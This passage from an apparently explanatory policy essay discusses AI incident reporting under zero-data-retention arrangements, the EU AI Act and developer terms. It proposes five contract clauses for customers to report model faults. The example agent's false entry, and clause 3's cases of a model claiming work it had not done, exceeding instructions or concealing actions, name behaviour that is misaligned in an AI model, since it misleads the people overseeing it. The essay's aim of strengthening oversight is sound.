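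The bank's agent probably belongs to the unregulated group. In finance, the high-risk category mainly covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, whereas the agent checks companies against a sanctions list. Even after December 2027, the Act would probably not require the bank to keep the agent's logs or report the false entry. Financial regulation might require both, but the logs and the report would be for the bank's supervisor rather than OpenAI.

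### What commercial terms ask of customers

OpenAI makes customers who turn on ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for their users' conduct and for complying with "any moderation and reporting requirements under applicable law". This term adds no reporting duty beyond what the law already requires, so if no law requires the bank to report the false entry, the term doesn't either.

The published OpenAI and Anthropic terms on retention and feedback also don't appear to require customers to report misbehavior by the model. A negotiated contract could add that duty. OpenAI grants ZDR only to customers who accept "additional requirements", which its documentation does not list in full.

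That approval step would be a good place to add a reporting duty, because the developer is already giving the customer something valuable and could ask for limited help in return without reducing confidentiality. The Code's commitment to clear reporting channels is another reason for the developer to add the duty.

### Five clauses that would leave ZDR in place

The following draft shows what a developer and a business customer could agree:

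> 1. The customer will keep the full requests and replies from its agents' sessions on its own systems for six months, or for one audit cycle plus 60 days if that is longer.
> 2. Each party will name a safety contact. The developer's contact will acknowledge a report within five working days and identify the team responsible for it.
> 3. The customer will notify the developer within ten working days of confirming that the model claimed work it had not done, exceeded its instructions or concealed an action. It will report serious incidents immediately. It may report harmless cases as a quarterly count, along with the number of sessions it checked.
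> 4. On request, the customer will share the relevant transcript after removing confidential material. If it can't do so lawfully, it will try to reproduce the fault with invented data. The developer will use the material only to investigate and correct the fault, will not train on the customer's text, and will delete the material within 12 months.
> 5. The developer will not treat a report as an admission of fault, or suspend or charge the customer for making it, unless the customer deliberately caused the reported conduct. The customer remains free to report to any authority.

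Storage for the first clause would cost very little. At two megabytes per session, the 3,100 files in the bank's example report would take up about six gigabytes, or less than a dollar a month at typical cloud prices. Securing the records costs more. They could also be stolen or sought through court orders, and the customer's lawyer would point out that privacy law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. The contract should therefore let privacy law override the retention period, as Article 26 does. The privacy objection is weaker for banks, which usually have to keep records of customer checks for years anyway, than for a company whose agent answers casual questions.

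Naming a contact takes a few hours of staff time a month at the bank, and more at the developer, which has to read the reports that arrive. Once the contact hears about a fault, the law may treat the whole company as knowing about it, which could start other reporting deadlines. But the same may happen even without a named contact, as soon as the company's auditor writes to the support desk. A shared mailbox for the role keeps reports from getting lost when someone changes jobs.

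The notice period is likely to be the hardest clause to negotiate. The bank would have to spend time confirming each fault, which could mean searching thousands of files and running several hundred tests. Its lawyer would say that "exceeded its instructions" is vague and that an honest mistake about the deadline would put the bank in breach. It helps to start the notice period only after the customer confirms the fault, and the parties could also exclude damages for late reports.

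Serious incidents need the separate rule because the vendor's legal deadline may start before its customer reports the incident to it. If the vendor's 15 days under Article 73 started when the customer became aware, a customer that used all ten working days would normally leave the vendor one day to file its own report.

The quarterly count takes little effort to produce and is unusually informative. The developer can turn "three false entries in 3,100 files" into a rate and compare it with other customers' rates, and the bank doesn't have to disclose anything about its applicants.

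Removing names and passport numbers from a transcript might take an employee a day. The lawyer would object to the fourth clause mainly because the text could still identify a client, or because sharing it could waive legal privilege, the right to keep advice from a lawyer confidential. The clause therefore lets the customer substitute invented data. The lawyer may also ask what happens if the developer has to pass the transcript to a regulator. Article 55 requires the AI Office to keep any information it obtains, including trade secrets, confidential, but other regulators may follow different rules.

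Protecting customers who report would limit the developer's freedom to act against accounts, which is why the draft excludes deliberate misconduct. The first part of the draft has a precedent. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, a developer does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident. The clause binds only the developer, so an applicant could still sue the bank and cite the report, and a financial supervisor could still fine the bank. SB 53 protects certain employees of developers who raise concerns, but not developers' customers.

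A developer that imposed all five clauses could lose business to a rival that offered ZDR without them, as Anthropic lost customers over its 30-day rule. The clauses require less of customers than that rule, since the developer receives only what the customer sends. A cautious developer could start with the contacts and the quarterly count, which most lawyers would find easier to accept than the other clauses.

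The clauses also have to apply to everyone between the model and the person who notices the fault. If a vendor builds a hiring agent on Claude and sells it to 200 employers, a contract between Anthropic and the vendor doesn't require those employers to report anything. The vendor would need to put a matching clause in its own contracts and promise to pass reports on to Anthropic. A gateway that offers ZDR from a settings page would have to put the terms on that page.
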